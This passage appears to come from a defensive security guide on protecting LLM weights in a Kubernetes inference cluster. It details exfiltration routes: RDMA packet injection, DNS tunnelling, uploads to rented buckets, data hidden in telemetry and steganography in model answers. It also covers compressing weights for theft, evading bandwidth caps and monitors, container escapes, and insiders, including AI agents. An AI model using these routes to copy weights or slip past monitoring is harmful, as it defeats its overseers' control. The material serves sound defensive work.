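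*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker doesn't need administrator rights. An RDMA packet identifies the connection it is meant for but not the one it came from, and the tested network cards let two programs on the same machine open connections to the same destination. An ordinary user could therefore send packets that looked exactly like another program's. The attacker also had to match a sequence number with about 16.8 million possible values, but the researchers' tool tried them all in 1.6 seconds.

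The same attack still worked in a test with IPsec encryption running in the network cards. IPsec protects the path between two addresses, and both users shared a card and an address, so the card encrypted the attacker's injected packets along with the legitimate ones.

An attacker on a different machine needs administrator rights there, because the receiving card also checks the sender's address. On Ethernet, the attacker can take over the sender's address. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns addresses, but the researchers found that an administrator could change a card's address for a few seconds before the subnet manager corrected it. That was long enough to begin the injection. IPsec stops this version of the attack on Ethernet.

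Disrupting connections was even easier. By forging the packets that tell a sender to slow down, the researchers slowed a connection from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. They could also make programs anywhere on the network close their connections. A thief gains little from this, but a model split over two nodes stops working if either node can't send its results.

The researchers injected packets to gain unauthorized access to networked disks, which would matter to a company that keeps its weights on such storage. In an attack on accelerator memory, what the attacker could read would depend on which memory the model server has registered with the network card. An attacker would get only partial results if the server registers just the buffers for outgoing results, but may also be able to read the weights if it registers large regions that include them. The experiments are four years old,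 and newer network cards have since replaced the ones tested, but InfiniBand's design lacks sender identification, and the researchers concluded that a thorough fix would require changing the protocol.

In the example cluster, the old test dashboard couldn't attempt any of this from an ordinary pod, which has no access to an RDMA card. The company should make sure that only the model servers have that access, and it shouldn't run other programs on the accelerator nodes.

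### What isolates the traffic

The simplest protection is a separate physical network that connects only the accelerator nodes. This often adds little expense because the model needs fast network cards and switches anyway. In a rented cluster, however, the cloud provider runs the switches and several customers' traffic may cross them, so a customer must rely on the provider to keep the traffic apart (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*).

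On shared Ethernet switches, administrators can assign the accelerator nodes' ports to their own virtual network (VLAN). This requires no new hardware and hardly affects speed, but one wrong setting on a switch can join two networks. Because the switch enforces the separation, the separation also applies to RDMA traffic, which bypasses the nodes' operating systems.

InfiniBand's equivalent is the partition. The subnet manager gives each card a list of partition keys, and cards discard packets that carry the wrong key. Switches can check the keys as well, which is safer because an attacker with full control of a node may be able to alter its card's settings. Partitions are a standard feature and barely slow traffic. But they don't encrypt anything, and whoever controls the subnet manager can change them.

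Kubernetes users can also write policies for second interfaces with MultiNetworkPolicy, a separate extension. These policies look much like standard network policies but name the additional network they apply to. One would close port 8000 on the company's second interface. However, the usual implementation relies on iptables, so it doesn't affect RDMA traffic.

Network hardware has to enforce the rules on RDMA traffic to avoid slowing it down. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which requires programmable switches and uses them to verify senders, control access and log RDMA traffic at full speed, without changes to the nodes' cards or software. Another option is a network card with its own processor, such as NVIDIA's BlueField-3. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests that such a card could issue short-lived memory keys and separate one customer's connections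 from another's, but doesn't present this as a proven defense.

All of these methods leave the data readable on the cable. RoCE has no encryption of its own, but some network cards can wrap it in IPsec, including those Taranov and colleagues tested. The company would need such cards at both ends and have to manage keys for each pair of addresses. IPsec stops wiretaps and forged packets from other machines, but not an attacker who shares the card. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues designed a more complete solution, sRDMA, in which the cards authenticate and encrypt the RDMA messages themselves. They demonstrated it on programmable adapters, but ordinary InfiniBand cards can't use it unless manufacturers build it in.

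Encryption is also available between accelerators, but it covers only part of the path. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can encrypt traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between accelerators, when all the chips run in the same confidential computing setup. They estimate that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20% latency and say that most companies run their models without it for that reason. Confidential computing also works only if every component takes part.

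Guo and Tomlinson describe NVLink as connecting hardware within a rack and InfiniBand-type networks as connecting racks to each other. The company's two nodes exchange their results by RDMA, so NVLink encryption wouldn't cover the link between them. A system that joins all sixteen accelerators by NVLink would solve this, but the company would have to buy different machines.

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, data should arrive at the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator should encrypt it again before it reaches anything the host machine can read. Current products don't yet meet this standard. The authors warn that chip makers need years to add such features, so companies that want them have to ask while the chips are still in design.

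A company at SL3 can reasonably carry the bulk data on a separate network or partition and keep control messages on the ordinary network, under the policy above and mutual TLS (mTLS). vLLM's guide also suggests an mTLS sidecar or IPsec where rules require encryption between nodes. Control messages are small, so the delay from a proxy is less likely to matter, though the company should measure it.

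The company should also check which route its data takes, because communication software can fall back to TCP if RDMA isn't working. It can send the model a long prompt and compare the byte counters of the RDMA cards with those of the pods' ordinary interfaces. If the ordinary interfaces carried gigabytes of data, the model will be slow, and partial results are crossing a network that the company meant only for control messages.

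## Outbound traffic and the time it takes to copy weights

An attacker who uses a flaw in vLLM to run code in one of the company's model servers can read the half of the weights held in that node's memory. With the server's credential, they can also download the whole file from the object store. But they still have to move a terabyte out of the cluster, and most of the controls described so far restrict inbound connections to a model server rather than outbound ones.

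The attacker would rather steal the credential for the object store, which is small enough to fit in a single chat answer. With it, they could download the weights to their own computer without the data crossing the cluster's network, so no limit on the cluster's traffic would stop them. The company should therefore make the store refuse downloads from outside the company's network, which the large cloud providers support, and use credentials that expire within an hour or so.

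### Default-deny egress and the egress gateway

Under the default-deny policy in "inference", a model server can so far connect only to DNS, istiod and the other model server. It also needs to reach the object store, but standard network policies list pods and addresses, not domain names. A cloud object store uses many addresses that change over time, so a rule broad enough to keep working may also allow connections to machines that an attacker can rent.

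Istio can recognize domain names, but it can't confine a compromised pod by itself. According to the Istio project, authorization policies control only inbound traffic. A separate setting, `outboundTrafficPolicy: REGISTRY_ONLY`, makes sidecars block connections to services that the company hasn't declared. The project describes this setting as best-effort because an attacker who controls a pod may be able to remove the rules that redirect traffic to its sidecar, or replace the sidecar. `REGISTRY_ONLY` is useful against accidents, such as a library that sends usage statistics to its developer.

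To secure outbound traffic, Istio recommends combining an egress gateway with a network policy. The egress gateway is a proxy that opens outside connections on behalf of other pods. A model server's outbound connection reaches the gateway as an inbound one, so the mesh can check the server's certificate there and apply an authorization policy. The network policy ensures that the server can't go around the gateway:

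```yaml
metadata:
  name: model-server-egress
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: egress-gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

The network plugin enforces this policy from outside the pod, so an attacker who gets past the sidecar still can't connect directly to the internet. The egress gateway needs its own policy that lets it open connections outside the cluster, and no pod in "inference" should have such a policy. The RDMA network needs to have no route to the outside, since these policies don't cover it.

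Istio's proxies, like some network plugins, may keep existing connections open after a policy change, so a company that discovers a theft in progress should also restart the proxies.

### The routes that remain

Every pod in the "inference" namespace may query the cluster's DNS service. When a pod looks up an outside name, the service normally forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data hidden in the names that a model server looks up. This is slow, because a name can have at most 253 characters. A stolen credential would take only a few lookups, but at about 150 bytes per lookup, a terabyte would take 6.7 billion, or 77 days at 1,000 lookups per second.

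A model server needs to look up only names inside the cluster, because the egress gateway can look up outside names itself. The company can give the model servers a DNS service that refuses all other names, or use Cilium rules to restrict which names a pod may look up. It should also set an alarm for an unusual number of lookups, since a model server needs very few once it is running.

The attacker can rent an object-store bucket from the company's cloud provider and upload the weights there. A network policy that allows connections to the company's own bucket also allows this upload, and a gateway that checks only the domain name may allow it too. Giving the model server a read-only credential doesn't prevent the upload, because the attacker can use their own credential.

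Cloud providers offer private endpoints, which connect a customer's network directly to the store and can restrict access to listed buckets. Alternatively, the egress gateway can itself open the encrypted connection to the store, which lets it read each request and allow only downloads from the company's bucket. In this case, Istio advises specifying which certificate authority and server names the gateway should accept.

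A better solution is to have a separate job download the weights to the node's disk before the model server starts, so the model server needs neither a route to the store nor a credential for it. The job handles no customer requests, which makes it much harder to attack. If a download helper runs inside the model server's pod, as in KServe, the model server still has a route to the store because a network policy applies to the whole pod.

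**Telemetry.** Model servers also send logs and performance data, often to an outside monitoring service. An attacker could hide weights in the logs and read them with a stolen employee login, or send data to their own account on the same service. The company should first send telemetry to a collector inside the cluster. The collector can drop unexpected fields, limit the size of each entry and add the company's key for the monitoring service, so the model servers don't need that key or a connection to the service.

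An attacker who controls a model server can put stolen data in the answers it sends to the attacker's own customer accounts. The router, the application and the gateway then deliver the data as ordinary replies. The company can't block this route without shutting down the chat service. The application can reject answers that contain long strings of numbers or don't read like language, but an attacker can hide data in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography.

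Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a figure of up to 5 hidden bits per English word. Suppose the company's cluster produces 20,000 tokens per second, or about 15,000 words. If every answer went to the attacker, they would receive 75 kilobits of hidden data per second, and copying a terabyte would take 3.4 years. An attacker whose accounts received 1% of the answers would need over 300 years. The 5-bit figure may be too low for the best methods, some of which can hide almost as much data as the randomness of the text allows.

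*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect data hidden in a model's output. A model server uses pseudorandom numbers to choose each token from the model's probabilities, so a separate machine with the same starting number, or seed, can repeat the calculation and check the choice. Hiding data requires choosing different tokens, which the check finds as mismatches. Rounding differences between machines also cause a few mismatches, so the check has to allow some, and an attacker can hide a small amount of data among them.

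In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of the output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would increase the copying time from about one day to more than 200 days. Checking a finished answer also takes less computing time than generating one, because the machine can process all its tokens at once. But the method works only if the attacker doesn't also control the checking machine, and it doesn't protect any other route.

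### Copying time under a bandwidth cap

Network policies and gateways restrict where data can go but not how much can be sent. The company can limit the volume by capping the rate at which data leaves the part of the network that holds the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* credits this idea to Greenblatt (2024) and explains that it works because a model's weights are larger than the text the model produces.

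The copying time depends on the size of the weights and the cap:

```
T = 8W / (fB)

T: copying time in seconds
W: size of the weights in bytes (8 bits each)
B: cap in bits per second
f: share of the cap that the thief can use
```

If the thief can use the whole cap (f = 1), copying one terabyte takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server's network connection. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

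The cap can't be lower than what the customers need. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 20,000 tokens per second come to 80,000 bytes (640 kilobits) per second. At that cap, a full copy takes about 145 days. But model servers usually stream answers token by token and wrap each token in a message with an identifier, the model's name and other details. If each message is 200 bytes, the cap has to be 32 megabits per second, and the thief can copy the weights in under three days.

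The streaming format therefore affects the copying time as much as the choice of cap does. The company can run a small program on the protected side of the link that removes the wrapping and sends only the text, and the router can put the wrapping back. The company could also compress the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses much better than weights, so compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. At one byte per token, the copying time would rise to 579 days.

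A thief who used the whole cap would block the customers' answers, and the company would soon notice. But a cap sized for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity at other times. If customers use 40% of the cap on average, a careful thief can use the remaining 60% and finish copying the weights in about 241 days, instead of 145 with the whole cap. The company can limit how much of this spare capacity a thief can use unnoticed by also comparing the bytes that leave with the number of tokens served. The token count has to come from outside the model servers, for example from the router, because an attacker could falsify a server's own figures.

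### Smaller copies of the weights

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies already reduce the precision of weights to save memory, for example from 16 bits per parameter to 8 or 4, but they need the compressed weights to run quickly. A thief can compress them much further because they can spend weeks restoring the weights after the theft.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They grouped its weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, and did the same with the remaining errors. Then they rebuilt the model and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The same training on random weights produced a score no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge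 came from the compressed weights. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and to 65.5% at 3 bits. The researchers used only 50 million tokens to restore this model, so a thief with more computing power might do better. They also suggest that compression by a factor of 160 may be possible for Llama-3-70B. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't test the rebuilt model's abilities.

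A reduction by a factor of 16 seems a reasonable assumption for planning. It would shrink one terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes:

| Cap | One terabyte | 62.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 800 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 32 megabits per second (200 bytes per token) | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 640 kilobits per second (4 bytes per token) | 145 days | 9 days |

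A thief gains less from reducing the precision of the weights if the company has already reduced it. Going from 8 bits per parameter to 1 bit shrinks one terabyte of weights to 125 gigabytes, so the copying time falls by a factor of only eight.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model the size of GPT-4 by hiding its weights in its answers. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts under the attacker's control and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days by their formula, and the thief would almost certainly be caught. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days, and the thief would have an 83% chance of success.

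The type of output the service offers matters even more. If each account also receives one image a day, the thief could take the compressed copy in less than four days. With half an hour of video a day, the thief could take even the uncompressed weights in under four hours. A text-only service like the company's is much easier to protect this way.

Making weights harder to compress has had little effect so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed copies became only 3 to 10% more costly.

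### Limits that companies and standards have set

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than most of the company's other security measures. Anthropic expected eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights before being noticed. The report gives no figures for the limits.

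According to Anthropic, the work had already been useful because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made attacks easier to detect. Anthropic saw the limits as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. The wider set of measures was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not governments that specifically target Anthropic or insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights.

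RAND recommends stricter limits for its higher security levels. At SL4, hardware should limit the total output of the protected systems, for example with cables that can carry only a certain amount of data. RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year but says that setting the right threshold needs more research. For the company's model, that would be 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying the full weights would take 20 years, and copying a 62.5-gigabyte version would take 15 months.

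The company couldn't run its chat service under this limit, because the service's answers come to 2.5 terabytes of plain text a year, 50 times the allowance. At 4 bytes per token, the limit allows about 400 tokens per second, which might be enough for a model that only a few researchers use.

At SL5, one of RAND's two options is a completely isolated network from which at most 50 gigabytes may leave each month, including on disks and paper. For a one-terabyte model, this limit is looser than SL4's, and a thief could fit a 62.5-gigabyte copy into two months' allowance. But several people have to review and approve everything that leaves. The other option is hardware that can run a model but can't output its weights. RAND expected companies to use such hardware for models that serve customers, though in 2024 it knew of none that existed.

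The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting output rates. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The example shows that both views can be right for different services, since the result depends mostly on how much output customers need.

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes a physical bandwidth cap one of its main defenses. It places every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated section of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. The draft leaves the rate to each organization, which is supposed to choose it based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects.

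The draft says this approach assumes the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs", and calls for other controls where they aren't. Over a full year, the company's service doesn't meet this assumption, because it sends customers text totaling two and a half times the size of the weights. Its cap could therefore delay a thief by months but not decades.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the output. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave, and programs there can summarize results and remove the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. If three quarters of the company's tokens were reasoning that customers never see, removing them before they reached the capped link would extend the time needed to copy the weights from 145 days to 579.

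*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more extreme design, in which the most capable model never writes to customers. A weaker model writes the answers and asks the stronger one questions, and the stronger one is limited to replies of a few bits. This would permit a very low cap on outbound traffic, but customers would mostly be using the weaker model.

### Objections to bandwidth caps

The link often carries other traffic too, such as backups or images for customers. The cap then has to be high enough for that traffic, and the thief can use the same capacity. The company can instead put only the accelerator nodes and the object store inside the boundary. The weights can then load at full speed, and little besides answers and telemetry needs to leave. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest separating language models from the systems that generate images and speech, so that the servers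 holding the language models' weights have to send out only text.

A cap on each site's outbound traffic gives less protection when a company keeps the weights at many sites, because an attacker can copy a different part from each. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If ten sites each have the cap that makes copying take 145 days, an attacker who controls all ten could finish in about two weeks. Breaking into ten sites needn't be ten times as hard as breaking into one, because they probably run the same software with the same flaws. The company can keep the weights at fewer sites, set each site's cap according to the total traffic from all of them, and send every site's traffic records to one team, but these measures don't fully restore the original delay.

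A training site also has to send new versions of a model to the serving cluster, which would take 145 days at 640 kilobits per second. Exempting these transfers from the limit would give a thief a fast way to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues instead require encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the limit. This is practical for an update every few weeks but not for training one model across several sites, which requires frequent exchanges of data. The draft treats multi-site training as an open problem.

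Frequent updates might make a slow theft harder, since parts of different versions may not fit together. A company could also change the weights without changing what the model does. Brown and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that an attacker can undo much of the change mathematically. They recovered a usable layer after a few dozen training steps. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so changing the weights may still delay a thief.

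The most serious objection to a cap is that a patient thief can copy the weights slowly. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief who needs 145 days has only a 13% chance of being caught. At 1% a day, the figure rises to 77%. A cap therefore needs good monitoring to be effective against a thief who can finish within months. If the copy takes several years, the cap may be enough by itself, because the model will be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

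Watermarks can help after a theft that nobody noticed. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was in use. Adding the code took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. If the company later found its model on someone else's servers, the code could show which site it had leaked from. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the code on purpose.

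### An exfiltration test

The only way to know whether these limits work is to try to get data out. At SL4, RAND recommends both automatic and manual tests. In the automatic tests, sometimes called blue-dye testing, a program inside the protected systems continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. In the manual tests, a team starts from a server that holds the weights and looks for overlooked ways out.

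The hypothetical company could use a one-gigabyte file of random data in place of the weights. Random data doesn't compress, and losing it does no harm.

1. Send the file to an outside test machine from a pod without egress restrictions. This confirms that the machine can receive it.
2. Put the file in a test pod that has a model server's labels and service account but receives no customer requests. Try to connect directly to the outside machine over TCP, UDP and ICMP, with the sidecar turned off. Every attempt should fail.
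3. Try the permitted routes. Look up names in a domain that the company owns, upload to a bucket that belongs to a different account, write the data to the logs, and return it in answers to a test customer.
4. Record how much data arrives on each route, how fast, and how long it takes for someone to respond to an alarm.
5. Repeat the successful transfers from both accelerator nodes at the same time. The total rate should stay under the cap.

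With a cap of 640 kilobits per second, the file should take at least three and a half hours to arrive. If it arrives in four minutes, that route is carrying about 32 megabits per second, and a thief could copy the full weights over it in under three days. The test also fails if the cap holds but nobody responds to the alarm, because the thief could then keep copying for the full 145 days.

The company should run the automatic tests continuously and repeat the full test after any change to the network plugin, the egress gateway or the telemetry system. The manual tests matter because the list in step 3 covers only the routes the company already knows about. For example, an engineer might have recently added a monitoring program with its own internet connection.

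## Compromise of a node, the control plane or an administrator

Network policies and mesh rules restrict what pods can do, but the software that enforces them runs on the nodes, and administrators change the rules through the control plane. An attacker who takes over a node, the control plane or an administrator's account can switch the rules off or bypass them. The attacker may reach the weights without connecting to vLLM.

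### Five positions, ranked

Istio's security model covers the worst case for each component, in which an attacker can run any code there. The table applies this model to the example cluster and lists the most dangerous position first.

| Position | What the attacker gains | Where the damage stops |
|---|---|---|
| API server | The whole cluster, including every pod and every policy | At outside systems that don't accept the cluster's credentials |
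| istiod | Certificates in any name, control of every proxy, and usually the cluster's stored passwords and keys | Generally no sooner than with the API server |
| A node | Every pod, proxy and key on that machine | At other nodes, unless a pod with wide permissions runs on this one |
| ztunnel | The node's networking and the keys of its mesh pods | At identities that have no pod on the node |
| An account that can edit mesh routing | The ability to divert traffic between services | At the authorization policies of the real destination |

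An attacker who controls the API server can, without a stolen certificate, open a shell in both model-server pods and read both halves of the weights, or delete every policy in the cluster. According to Istio, a mesh can do little to contain this.

Taking over istiod is nearly as bad. The attacker can issue themselves a certificate in the router's name and configure the model servers' proxies to accept every caller. Istiod doesn't manage the network policies, so those would stay in force at first. But istiod can usually read Kubernetes Secrets, where a cluster stores passwords and keys, and some of these may give the attacker access to the rest of the cluster.

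Kubernetes and Istio are designed to keep an attacker who compromises one node from taking over the cluster. Whether this works depends on what runs on the node. If istiod shares a machine with the chat application, an attacker who escapes from the application's container also gains control of istiod. The company should keep istiod and the waypoints on nodes that run no customer-facing pods.

Many monitoring tools have a read-only form of the Kubernetes permission `nodes/proxy`, which still lets them run commands in any pod. IT-Connect's *Kubernetes refuse de patcher cette faille de type RCE* credits the discovery to the researcher Graham Helton, who counted 69 affected Helm charts, including those of Prometheus and Datadog. In January 2026, Kubernetes replied that the permission works as intended.

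An attacker who takes over any node might find such a tool's token there and use it to run commands in a model server on another node. These commands go through the kubelet rather than vLLM's port, so the mesh's path rules don't apply. A tool that needs only metrics can use the narrower `nodes/metrics` permission.

An attacker can also get into a node below its operating system. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair a machine remotely. It connects to a separate management network, which Kubernetes policies don't cover. Whoever controls this processor can change the machine's firmware, and malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system or even a new disk. The company should let only a few administrative machines reach the management network.

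The routing account is the weakest of these positions, but Istio's routing rules can affect traffic from services outside the namespace they belong to. Someone with a stolen developer account in "app" could divert the gateway's calls to a fake chat application and collect customers' prompts. They might not be able to pass the prompts on to the real application, because its authorization policy accepts only the gateway's identity. Customers would then get errors or made-up answers, which the company would probably notice.

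### Permission to create pods

Anyone who can create pods in the "inference" namespace can give a pod the router's label and service account, because both are fields in the pod's configuration. The pod then passes both the network policies and the mesh's checks, so an attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

The same person can run their pod under the `model-operator` account and replace the weights, or attach a Secret from the namespace to the pod and read the storage credential in it. Permission to create pods in "inference" is therefore close to permission to copy the model. Permission to create Deployments or scheduled jobs has the same effect, because Kubernetes creates pods from them.

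The company can narrow permissions so that only an automated deployment system can create pods in "inference", using configuration that a second engineer has approved. Engineers can keep read access to everything except Secrets. They shouldn't have permission to run commands in existing pods, because that would let them act as the router without creating a pod. The deployment system becomes a valuable target, so it needs protection similar to the API server's.

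**Admission rules.** The API server can check each new pod against rules before accepting it. Kubernetes has a built-in set called "baseline", which forbids pods from using the node's network, mounting its directories or running with full privileges. Without these rules, someone who can create pods can often take over the node.

Two parts of the example cluster conflict with the baseline rules. In sidecar mode, Istio by default adds to each pod a setup container that needs special network rights. Istio recommends using its CNI plugin instead, which limits those rights to one pod per node. RDMA programs usually need permission to lock memory, which the baseline rules also forbid, so the company has to write its own version of the rules for the model servers that makes only that exception.

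A custom rule can also restrict the `router` account to pods that run the router's approved image, identified by its hash. The rule should require a specific start command too, because otherwise someone could run a shell from the approved image.

Giving each trust level its own namespace keeps their credentials separate, because a pod can use only the service accounts and Secrets in its own namespace. If the company moves the router out of the "inference" namespace, someone who can create pods in the router's new namespace can query the model but can't use a model server's storage credential.

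**Separate nodes or clusters.** Kubernetes can mark a node with a "taint" so that only pods with a matching "toleration" run there. The pod's creator also chooses the toleration, so this too needs an admission rule.

A separate cluster for the router and model servers gives stronger protection because it has its own API server and istiod. An attacker who takes over the application's cluster can still send the model questions but can't open a shell in a model server. The company has to run two control planes, and its network policies have to identify callers from the other cluster by address instead of by label. The two clusters also need separate certificate authorities, or the application cluster's istiod could issue certificates that the model servers accept as the router's.

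### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA accelerators. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could use the flaw to gain full control of the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments.

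1. The attacker gets a container of their own onto an accelerator node. They might rent space on a shared service, misuse permission to create pods, or trick the company into running a malicious image.
2. The toolkit prepares the container with elevated permissions, and the flaw lets the attacker's code run during that step.
3. The attacker now controls the node and can read the data and models of everyone else who uses it.

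A network policy would not have prevented the escape, because none of these steps requires a connection to another pod. The policy's filters also run on the node, where the attacker can now remove them. Filters on other nodes would still work, and so would a bandwidth cap enforced by equipment outside the node. The company's best protection would have been to refuse unapproved images and run only model servers on its accelerator nodes. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes.

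Wiz concluded that containers are not a strong security barrier and advised adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. Containers on a machine share its Linux kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough for an attacker to escape. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. Human reviewers missed one of them, CVE-2026-72018, which an AI system built by the company XBOW later found.

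Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced accelerator support for Kata Containers in March.

Virtual machines have flaws too. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* describes CVE-2026-47243, which let an attacker with root rights inside a Kata container run code as root on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixes the flaw. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes CVE-2026-99999, which let a virtual machine read parts of its host's memory by sending malformed network packets. Linux developers merged a fix on October 14, 2026, but some distributions were slow to deliver it.

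### From the pod network to the whole cluster

A flaw in ingress-nginx, a gateway that brings outside traffic into a cluster, let attackers take control of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and estimates that more than 40% of clusters used the software.

1. The attacker controls any pod in the cluster. They need no password or special permission.
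2. From there, they connect to the port on which ingress-nginx checks proposed routing configurations. Only the API server needs this port, but by default any pod can reach it.
3. Other flaws in ingress-nginx let a malicious configuration make it misbehave. Normally an attacker would need permission to create routing configurations, but the open port removes this requirement.
4. By default, ingress-nginx can read every Secret in the cluster. With those, the attacker can often take over the cluster.

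In the example cluster, the Secrets could include vLLM's API key and the credential for the object store, so an attacker who had taken over only the old test dashboard could have obtained the whole model.

A network policy would have helped here. Wiz's *IngressNightmare* lists a policy that admits only the API server among the measures for companies that couldn't update immediately, and Datadog Security Labs similarly advises making the port accessible only from the control plane. If the hypothetical company used ingress-nginx as its gateway, the policy could look like this:

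```yaml
metadata:
  name: ingress-nginx
  namespace: edge
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app.kubernetes.io/name: ingress-nginx}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
  - from:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.0.0.10/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

The first rule lets anyone reach the port for customers. The second lets only the API server, here at 10.0.0.10, reach the checking port. The policy uses an address because the API server usually isn't an ordinary pod with labels. If the company had left the port number out of the first rule, every pod could have reached both ports, and customers would have noticed no difference.

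The mesh would have been less useful, because the API server normally has no mesh certificate and administrators usually have to exempt the ports it connects to from strict mutual TLS. The policy only closes the route to the flaw, and Kubernetes' main advice was to install version 1.11.5 or 1.12.1.

### Storage credentials and extra copies

Anyone who can read Secrets in the "inference" namespace can get a storage credential the company keeps there. By default, Kubernetes doesn't encrypt Secrets in etcd, the control plane's database, so a backup of etcd may also expose the credential. The company can avoid storing it by having the cloud provider issue short-lived credentials to a service account, but an attacker who can create pods under that account can still request one.

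An administrator of the company's cloud account can get the model weights without going through the cluster. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this could happen even if the weights are encrypted. An attacker with a stolen administrator account finds the encrypted file in its storage bucket, looks up which key protects it, and edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. Network policies and mesh rules don't apply because no pod is involved.

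Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This would suit the hypothetical company, whose model servers need the key only when they start. An attacker who stole the administrator account while the service was offline would be unable to get the key right away, but could wait for the next restart.

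These protections don't help if an attacker finds an unencrypted copy of the model. Training usually leaves one behind, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying it once the encrypted version is ready. The company should also search for copies in old buckets, backups, engineers' test machines and the local disks of retired nodes. If every stored copy is encrypted, the company can retire a model by destroying its keys, even if it has lost track of some of the files, but any copies that someone has already decrypted will remain usable.

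A thief may also steal an encrypted copy in the hope of getting the key later. Using different keys for different copies limits how much one stolen key can unlock.

### Insiders

Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could steal a model by abusing their access, or expose it by accident, and that autonomous AI agents are now "insiders" as well. An insider with full administrator rights can create a pod, read a Secret or change a policy with everyday commands, without exploiting any of the flaws described above.

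If ten engineers each have full control of the cluster, a thief has to bribe, threaten or deceive only one of them, or infect one laptop. If every change to "inference" requires a second person's approval, the thief needs two people, or one who can trick another into approving the change. The rule has to cover emergency accounts too, because these can usually bypass the normal process.

Thiergart and colleagues require such dual authorization for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and suggest enforcing it with keys split between people. Their draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with stricter background checks and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Nobody can write and run code interactively on machines with direct access to the weights, because all code must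 pass tests and be signed before it runs there.

It isn't clear that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop the most capable states. The draft lists this as an open question and says government help may be necessary.

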